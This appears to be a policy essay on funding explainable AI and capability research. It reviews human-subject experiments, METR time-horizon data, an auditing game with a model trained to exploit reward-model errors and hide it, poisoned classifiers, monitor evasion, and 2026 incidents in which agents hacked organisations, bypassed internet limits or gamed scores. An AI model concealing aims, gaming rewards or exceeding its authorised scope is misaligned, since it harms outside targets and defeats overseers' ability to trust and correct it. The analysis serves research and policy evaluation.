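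People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's work only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make them do worse. Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. Advocates of explanation hope for this result, but the slides don't give the size of the effect, and other experiments have found the opposite.

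The programme measured trust as well, and found that people trusted a system much more if it could also take advice from them. But trust is a poor measure of reliability, because a person who trusts a faulty system more is worse off.

In one of the programme's studies, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples chosen to explain how an algorithm looked for a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. A radiologist has to do both to catch a mistake, so understanding the algorithm was only part of what they needed.

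### An apartment with three bathrooms

The best evidence on how people use a fully readable model comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, a formula that added up amounts for facts such as floor area and number of bathrooms. The researchers varied whether participants saw the formula or only its predictions, and whether it used two facts or eight. On ordinary apartments everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

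In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula understood the model well enough to guess its predictions better than any other group. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model as a black box, even though following the model more closely would have made them more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored how few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. Anyone who could see the formula could have worked out that bathrooms alone accounted for $1.05 million. Yet the people who saw it corrected the price less than the people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to American averages, had the same result.

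The later experiments suggest a reason. When participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The formula probably gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual apartment. If so, a bank could help its loan officers more by warning them that an applicant is unlike most past borrowers than by displaying the points better.

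The participants in the first two experiments were members of the public who received a flat $2.50 however well they did. A loan officer who used one scorecard every day would have more practice and more reason to be careful. The result still counts against the case for interpretability by design, because the expected benefit did not appear even though the explanation was completely faithful. It does not affect Rudin's other reason for wanting readable models, which is that the person being assessed can find a mistake in her own file. A rejected applicant will check that file much more carefully than a study participant checks the details of an unfamiliar apartment.

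### Persuasive explanations

Many earlier studies found that explanations improve people's decisions, but most of them used an AI that was much better at the task than the people were. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone did so 87.0% of the time. Explanations brought people closer to the AI's level, but the best policy would have been to let the AI decide alone.

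Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could catch the other's mistakes. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They earned more for correct answers, and copying the AI was not enough to earn the highest bonuses in the review tasks.

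On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer brought no further gain, with those participants scoring 88%. Highlights chosen by a person did not help significantly either.

The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $g$ the gain when it is right and $l$ the loss when it is wrong. The change in overall accuracy is

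$$a\,g - (1-a)\,l.$$

If the AI is right in 84% of cases, a 1-point gain in accuracy on those cases cancels a 5.25-point loss on the rest. A hospital could therefore introduce explanations, see no change in average accuracy, and miss noticeably more of the AI's mistakes.

The book reviews were an exception. Explanations there made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes without help.

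Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining two possible answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, since someone who rejects a wrong answer to a law question still has three others to choose from.

On the beer reviews, 70% of the people who got this kind of explanation, with highlights chosen by a person, said the AI had been useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A government that based its decision on a survey of its staff would therefore have bought the explanations.

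### More recent experiments

Some later experiments have had results more favorable to explanations. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 people without medical training to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. One group had no AI, one saw an AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance. Radiology reports are hard for laypeople, so this result fits DARPA's finding that a task has to be difficult enough for explanations to help.

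*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures *appropriate reliance*, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Explanations in ordinary language raised this by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The researchers found no measurable drop in how often people overruled wrong advice, the harm Bansal and colleagues had found, though they could have missed a small one. They did find a drop when they gave people more detail by splitting the AI's advice into a separate recommendation for each type of input.

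Other results are less encouraging. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reports a small medical experiment in which the format of the explanation changed people's reported mental effort and their trust in the AI, but had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explanation with an average of 285 participants. Several found that explanations increased trust and reliance, while others found that they increased mental effort, slowed people down or did not increase trust.

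*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the value of AI support depends on the task, and recommends measuring how well people recover from the AI's errors as well as how confident they feel. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise when the AI was wrong. It also notes that people are more likely to question a decision if a written explanation conflicts with a visual one. An explanation may therefore help more if it gives the reader something to check than if it only makes the answer sound more reasonable.

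Some medical researchers doubt that doctors need explanations. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of clinicians, cites a proposal to test models rigorously, both in the hospital that developed them and elsewhere, as a more direct way to get what explanations are meant to provide. A hospital that can afford only one should probably start with the tests, because nobody can say in advance whether explanations will help its doctors.

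### What researchers usually measure

If the benefit depends so much on the task and the reader, developers need to test each kind of explanation on the people who will use it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, which describes a broad literature review, reports that most developers don't do this.

CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Putting Explainable AI to the Test”* points to a similar gap. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed papers on recommendation systems, which suggest items such as films or products. It found that researchers used "explainable" and "interpretable" inconsistently and evaluated their claims in five ways, from case studies to trials in actual use. They strongly favoured checking whether a system matched its specification over checking whether it worked in the real world. The second bank could use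 a specification check to confirm that its explanation tool always lists three features in order of weight, but it would not learn whether any applicant had used the list to correct an error.

CSET cautions that other fields may differ. It advises governments to invest in standards for such evaluations and in people who can judge them. The experiments need not cost much. Bansal and colleagues paid their participants an average of $3.35 or $6.30, depending on the task, so paying all 1,626 cost between $5,000 and $10,000. Researchers' salaries would add far more, but a funder could ask for a test like this in any grant for explanation methods without making the grant much larger.

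### Searching a model for a planted flaw

Mechanistic explanations are usually read by researchers, who have more time and skill than a loan officer. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) tests whether researchers could use such explanations to discover a fault they knew nothing about.

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second AI that scores the chatbot's answers to imitate human judgement. A team at Anthropic invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The team taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, that reward models make these mistakes, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. It had evidently learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, and not just 47 separate habits. The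 team also trained it never to admit this.

Four other teams, who didn't know what was wrong with the model, then investigated it. They had to explain its odd behaviour and list the 52 mistakes. The three teams that succeeded could all search the model's training data, and their breakthrough came when they found the few documents that described the mistakes. The fourth team, which failed, had no access to the data.

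With only four teams, three successes mean the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, at 95% confidence. The teams' access to the model also varied, so the training data may not be the only reason their results differed. Anthropic itself advises against strong conclusions and points out that a real flaw might not come from a small set of documents that explain it.

The fastest researcher to succeed took 90 minutes, using a *sparse autoencoder*. This tool rewrites a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and checked which features became active. One of them led to the documents about reward models.

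Anthropic first thought the tool had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. Its researchers then used the same sentence in an ordinary search for training documents with a similar meaning. The search found the documents just as well, so that step did not require looking inside the model.

The researchers also tried a harder case, in which an auditor sees the model put chocolate in an omelette and doesn't know why. Searching the training data for omelettes finds recipes but no explanation. The sparse autoencoder showed that features about the mistakes of reward models were active while the model was writing the recipe. The researchers switched those features on and off and could confirm that the features made the model add chocolate. This is the experiment's best evidence for interpretability, because it traces a strange behaviour to its cause before the auditor knows what to search for.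 But the researchers already knew the answer, and Anthropic says its work so far doesn't show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

Some of the other methods were much simpler. The model did not reveal its secret when it wrote only the assistant's replies, but when the researchers had it write the user's messages too, those messages sometimes included questions about the central part of the model's behaviour.

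An agency that wants outsiders to examine the models it buys should consider whether they will need the training data, which the successful teams had. The secure computers that Bau and colleagues propose would give auditors access to a model's internal calculations but not to its training data. This one experiment suggests that the data would be at least as useful to them, and companies may be just as reluctant to share it.

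The experiment is hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and that some auditors are more skilled than others. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open copy of the flawed model with its datasets. Any research group can now compare tools on the same flaw, but the flaw is too widely known to surprise another human team.

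### Simpler tools that did as well

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They had tested whether the tool helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples, and found that it did worse than a simple baseline.

Small differences in accuracy matter a lot for a monitor like this. Suppose 100 out of a million prompts are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them but raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 harmful prompts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A developer would therefore need a very good reason to choose a monitor whose parts have readable names over a more accurate one.

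*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a separate study, tested sparse autoencoders on many datasets. They sometimes did better than simple methods on a single dataset, but the researchers found no way of combining the two that consistently beat the simple methods alone. On tasks where a readable tool should have an advantage, such as finding misleading patterns or poor-quality data, simple methods gave similar results.

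The simple methods in that study were mostly probes, which also read the network's internal activity. The results therefore count against one way of looking inside a model and are mildly encouraging about a simpler one. Probes are of limited use in audits because someone must first know what to look for and collect labelled examples of it, which the auditor with the chocolate omelette could not have done.

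*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, accepts that some future form of sparse autoencoder may prove useful, but criticizes how the field has evaluated them. Most studies scored sparse autoencoders on technical measures, such as how accurately they reproduced a network's activity, and few compared them with standard methods on a practical task. CSET found much the same habit among people who build recommendation systems.

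### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Laura Hiscott go further in the online magazine AI Frontiers, arguing that more than a decade of work and millions of dollars spent on mechanistic interpretability have produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. They want funders to give it fewer resources and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

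Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is a mistake to aim to understand a large network through its inner workings. Such a network is a complex system like the weather, and meteorologists forecast rain without following each molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short an explanation captured everything, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that worked as well. The explanation must therefore leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the rare cases, where no simple rule applies and many of the dangers lie.

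This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in terms a person can follow, and it weighs against Sharkey and colleagues' goal of predicting a network's behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. It applies much less to narrower questions. The third bank wants to know whether missed payments drive its model's refusals, and one sentence could answer that even though the model is complex.

Their other argument rests on the field's record, including the highlighted pictures, BERT and DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of intensive work, researchers found a group of units in Chinchilla that seemed to carry out one task. Those units did it less well when the researchers changed the task's format slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved. The list is damaging, but it includes only disappointments. It omits Anthropic's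 audit from two months earlier, and OpenAI's sparse models, with their nine-connection circuit for closing quotation marks, came later. However, those models are small, and one audit is a modest result for ten years of research.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it only an assumption that networks contain processes humans could understand. Theory alone is unlikely to settle this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view would gain support if explanations repeatedly predicted how large models behaved on new kinds of input, while more cases like Chinchilla would support the critics.

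Hendrycks and Hiscott propose working from the top down instead. In *representation engineering*, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks is recommending his own line of research, which is a reason for some caution. His proposal also involves studying and changing a model's internals, so a funder who accepted all his criticisms would mostly move money from one way of understanding general-purpose models to another.

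### Reliability and security

The most direct evidence that explanation methods can make a system itself more reliable comes from DARPA's programme. Researchers at Berkeley took a technique for showing which parts of a picture a classifier relied on and used it to check the classifier's first answer. The program compared the evidence behind that answer with the evidence the classifier had relied on in training, and could then change its mind. Turek gives the results for one type of network:

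| Photographs | Accuracy without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

On bird photographs, the check removed about 15% of the errors. No person had to read an explanation, so the difficulties people had with apartments and beer reviews did not arise. But these gains are on standard collections of photographs. A reliable system must also work under conditions it was not trained on, which the table does not measure.

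The programme's main security result is about *poisoned* classifiers, which an attacker has corrupted during training so that they fail when a particular trigger appears. With a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, people could find signs of poisoning by testing possible triggers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. The work also showed that people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model, because they didn't need the exact trigger. In this case, understanding the system revealed a danger that defenders might otherwise have underestimated.

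Explanations can themselves be made misleading, as *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) demonstrates.

Deliberate attacks are also a harder test than chance failures. If a monitor stops 99% of harmful prompts, someone who tries 100 different prompts, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past it, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Average accuracy on a fixed set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well the monitor would withstand a person who keeps trying. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that representation engineering has made models more robust to attack, but they give no figures. Neither the audit nor the tests of sparse autoencoders measured whether researchers' understanding of a deployed model helped it withstand more attacks.

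Anthropic's audit is closer to a security test than to a reliability test, since the model was concealing its aim. But the team that planted the flaw cooperated with the auditors and gave them a representative sample of the training data. A hostile contractor would have good reason to withhold the kind of documents that revealed the flaw in this audit.

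## Whether more capable systems are more reliable and secure

A model that gets more tasks right is, to that extent, more dependable. Those who favor funding capability first also expect stronger models to become dependable enough for work where mistakes have serious consequences, and to help protect computers and make AI safe.

### How long a task a model can complete

The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI. It gives models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks while it times them. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds in half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon describes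 how hard the work is, not how long a model can run unattended.

METR runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five.

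| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 19% |

METR tested the first two models on its original set of tasks and Mythos Preview on a newer, larger one, so the rows are only roughly comparable. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the newer set take eight hours or more, and only five of those have measured human times (METR, 2026).

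Both horizons have still grown quickly. The 80% horizon rose about twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart 13 months apart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa, West and colleagues attribute this mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. In their data, the 80% horizon doubled at almost exactly the same pace. This is the best evidence that reliability comes with capability, at least for a fixed task. If a model completes a task half the time today, a later model will probably complete it four times in five.

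### If the chance of failure were constant

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves with each further stretch of length $h$, like a radioactive material, and the horizon for any success rate $p$ is

$$h \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

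The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes as about the same as for older models.

The gap suggests that Opus 4.5 failed at a fair number of short tasks while completing others that would take a person most of a working day. Someone who knew only the 50% horizon would expect it to be far more reliable on half-hour tasks than it was.

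Most serious uses need a success rate above 80%. If the chance of failure were constant, the 99% horizon would be about 1.5% of the 50% horizon, or four minutes for Opus 4.5. But fitting METR's curve to the model's two published horizons gives a $\beta$ of about 0.58 and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, nearly all of them free of errors. The formula for aircraft failures gives the same number ($3/0.01 = 300$). METR adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

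Supporters of funding capability can reply that the wait for high reliability may be short. If the chance of failure is constant, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon. That takes nearly four years if horizons double every seven months. According to METR's note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, and at that pace the wait would be under two years. If METR's curve for Opus 4.5 is more accurate than the constant-failure assumption, the wait is about 11 doublings, or more than three years even at the faster pace.

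### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Opus 4.5's published 80% horizon of 27 minutes is not solid evidence of a special weakness, because its 50% horizon is so uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the true value is at the bottom of that range, a constant chance of failure per minute would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the published 27.

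METR's horizon estimates also depend on the shape of its curve, under which a capable model almost never fails at very easy tasks. A few careless failures on those tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. In a March note, METR (2026) tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The change lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80% horizon.

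Across recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, its horizons would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and 54 minutes. The 80% horizon would then be 29% of the 50% horizon, close to the 32% expected from a constant chance of failure. A single curve might not produce both changes, but much of the gap between the horizons could come from the choice of curve. In March 2026, METR also corrected a calculation mistake that had pushed the two horizons of strong models further apart.

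Even a real gap would not show how the chance of failure changes during a task. In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis that fitted a more flexible curve had persuaded him that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even when the chance of failure is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1,000 minutes and the other half 20 minutes. The 50% horizon over the whole mixture is then about 83 minutes, and the 80% horizon is only about 14 minutes, or 17% of the 50% horizon.

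Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot separate these explanations, and uses repeated runs instead. If each task has its own constant chance of failure, however much the tasks differ, then

$$P(\text{two runs succeed at length } t) = P(\text{one run succeeds at length } 2t).$$

For the five most capable models in METR's original data, two runs both succeeded more often than this. That is evidence against the chance of failure staying level or falling during a task. It could mean that errors compound, or that a task's difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a person needs. In METR's newer data, the result disappears when Zhao uses only the tasks with measured human times. His method also rests on assumptions that he says can't be verified from the data, so the question remains open.

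A buyer may care more about how failures are spread across tasks. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An office could safely use GPT-5 for the jobs it always completes if it could tell in advance which ones those were. Otherwise, it would have to check every result.

METR's tasks cover a narrow kind of work, since they are self-contained and a computer can score them. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that the third bank's model can read a scanned payslip.

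### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether models become more reliable as they become more accurate, judging reliability by qualities borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. They ran 15 models repeatedly on two sets of tasks, reworded instructions, changed date formats and made the models' tools return errors. They also compared each model's stated confidence with its results. They conclude that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability over 24 months of model releases. Models from all the leading companies did about equally well, so a buyer could not solve the problem by changing supplier.

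They say consistency and predictability most need research. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a submission to a government inquiry based on the same work, adds that agents often cannot tell when they are likely to fail, even when nobody is attacking them. This matters to the office deciding which jobs to hand over to agents.

The finding is easy to overstate, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. Robustness to rewording, for example, is

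$$\frac{\text{accuracy with reworded instructions}}{\text{accuracy with the original instructions}}.$$

If robustness is scored as accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, a model that falls from 40% to 36% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 80% to 72%. The second model is much more reliable in the ordinary sense, because it gets twice as many of the reworded tasks right. Rabanser and colleagues show, however, that the failures that remain in more capable models are nearly as erratic as those of weaker ones, which matters most where a single failure can do serious damage. They mention an AI assistant that deleted a company's production database despite instructions forbidding it. They leave harm of this kind out of their overall score because an average could hide the danger of a model that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%.

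### Finding and repairing software flaws

More capable models can help defenders. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, teams entered automatic systems that combined language models with conventional tools for analysing programs. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152, far less than a day of an expert's time.

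The systems found 11 planted flaws that they did not repair. An attacker with a similar system could find those flaws too, and would need only one. Whether more capable systems make the world's software safer therefore depends on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws these systems find. A large software company may do so within days, but a hospital with old equipment may take months, and better tools for finding flaws make it less safe during that time.

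Companies try to give defenders an advantage by restricting access to their models' strongest cyber abilities. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that it treats GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while selected organisations get fuller access. The restriction slows attackers but also leaves most hospitals and small firms without the best tool for checking their own systems.

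### Agents that exceeded their permission

The 2026 record on keeping AI systems from harming others is worse. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported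 in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These cases do not show that stronger models break rules more often. Nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, and some of the fault lay with the people who set up the tests. But a weaker model would have done less damage. If a company runs $N$ agents, each has a chance $a$ of attempting something forbidden, and an attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the expected number of breaches is

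$$N \times a \times s.$$

If a new model attempts half as many breaches as its predecessor but each attempt is four times as likely to succeed, breaches double. For breaches to fall, behaviour has to improve enough to offset both the models' growing skill and the growing number of agents.

In a simulation, Britain's AI Security Institute measured how often AI models attacked targets outside their assignment and completed the attack. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, did so in 29.2% of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because only completed attacks count, Sol may have tried less often, or tried as often and failed more. The distinction hardly matters to the target. The 29.2% does not estimate how the released product would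 behave, however, because the safeguards exist to prevent such attacks.

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The new model may have been worse than the old one in this respect, or OpenAI may have become stricter after the summer. Either way, a more advanced model did not meet a standard its developer considered necessary, and greater capability alone had not fixed the problem. The testing did work, because OpenAI found the fault before the public had the model.

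### Automated safety research

Capable models might help correct such behaviour. Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten faults that other researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. The agents could see each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

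The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

Raising a model from 60% to 80% on a test of honesty, for example, counts as one half. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests, so a method had to improve the model on every test to score above zero. They disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

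For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for a larger trial still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as big. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, these methods reduced nearly all the faults. Against jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with changes to an internal signal that earlier researchers had linked to refusals, so at least one success drew on research into how models work.

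To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers for 30 ideas on seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a person. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors for training.

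Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and could not see how it did, while the agents revised theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the best favours lucky ones. If all 150 had been equally good and differed only by random noise, the best would still have scored more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. The participants averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and may not represent the strongest people in the field. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

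They also tested whether a model could help align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a test covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is impressive for the effort involved, but Sonnet 5's work targeted the same ten faults, and a model can have faults that the test doesn't cover.

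A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning, among other records, flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a flagged attempt. But they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

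A harder problem would remain even if every agent were honest, because people have to judge much safety research for themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated researchers could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company would then release an unsafe model believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this danger by choosing faults that already had tests.

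They expect the next faults to be harder to test for. Some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would also take days, and safety research could fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get. A public funder who wanted to use automated researchers could therefore start by paying people to build tests for faults that have none yet.

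## What public money adds to private spending

NSF spends over $700 million a year on AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on buildings and equipment in under nine hours. A grant's value therefore depends less on its size than on whether a company would have paid for the same research anyway.

Suppose a project costs $10 million, would earn a company $4 million and would be worth $30 million to everyone else. The company will turn it down, so a public grant for it buys something new. If the company expected to earn $12 million, it would do the work without help, and the grant would only save it money. If companies would have paid for a share $d$ of the work that a grant of size $G$ supports, the research that the grant adds is

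$$G(1-d).$$

The $40 million that the Pentagon lists for AI Forge would add $30 million of research if $d$ were 25%, but only $4 million if $d$ were 90%. Nobody can observe $d$ directly, because that would require knowing what companies would have done without the grant. A funder has to estimate it from companies' incentives and what they already fund.

### The case from neglect

DARPA argues that $d$ is low for the AI Forge challenges. The armed forces need AI that works with old equipment, passes strict certification and stays dependable when it acts too fast for people to supervise. Solving these problems brings companies no early income, so DARPA considers them "underfunded and under-explored". Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, adds that some of this research is hard for a frontier company or a university to do alone, because it needs both the company's scale and the university's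 deep research.

The argument is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Few commercial customers need an agent that can work across several levels of military secrecy without leaking anything, but every company that sells agents would like to know why one failed after a long series of steps. DARPA published its list of challenges in June 2026. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and incidents like that give companies a stronger commercial reason to find out what their models are doing.

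DARPA also hopes that companies will eventually take over these lines of research, and one aim of AI Forge is to make them less risky so that frontier companies will invest in them. If this works, $d$ will rise, and the government should then spend the money on something else.

### What companies already pay for

Private investors have put substantial money into interpretability. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells tools for inspecting and editing models, raised $7 million in 2024 and $50 million in April 2025. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The three rounds total $207 million, about five times the figure for AI Forge.

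OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The two companies talked several times that summer, while OpenAI was trying to understand its security breaches. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and served several developers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. A takeover price is not research spending, since it includes the buyer's hopes for future sales. Still, an offer of that size, even if only considered, makes it hard to say that industry neglects the field.

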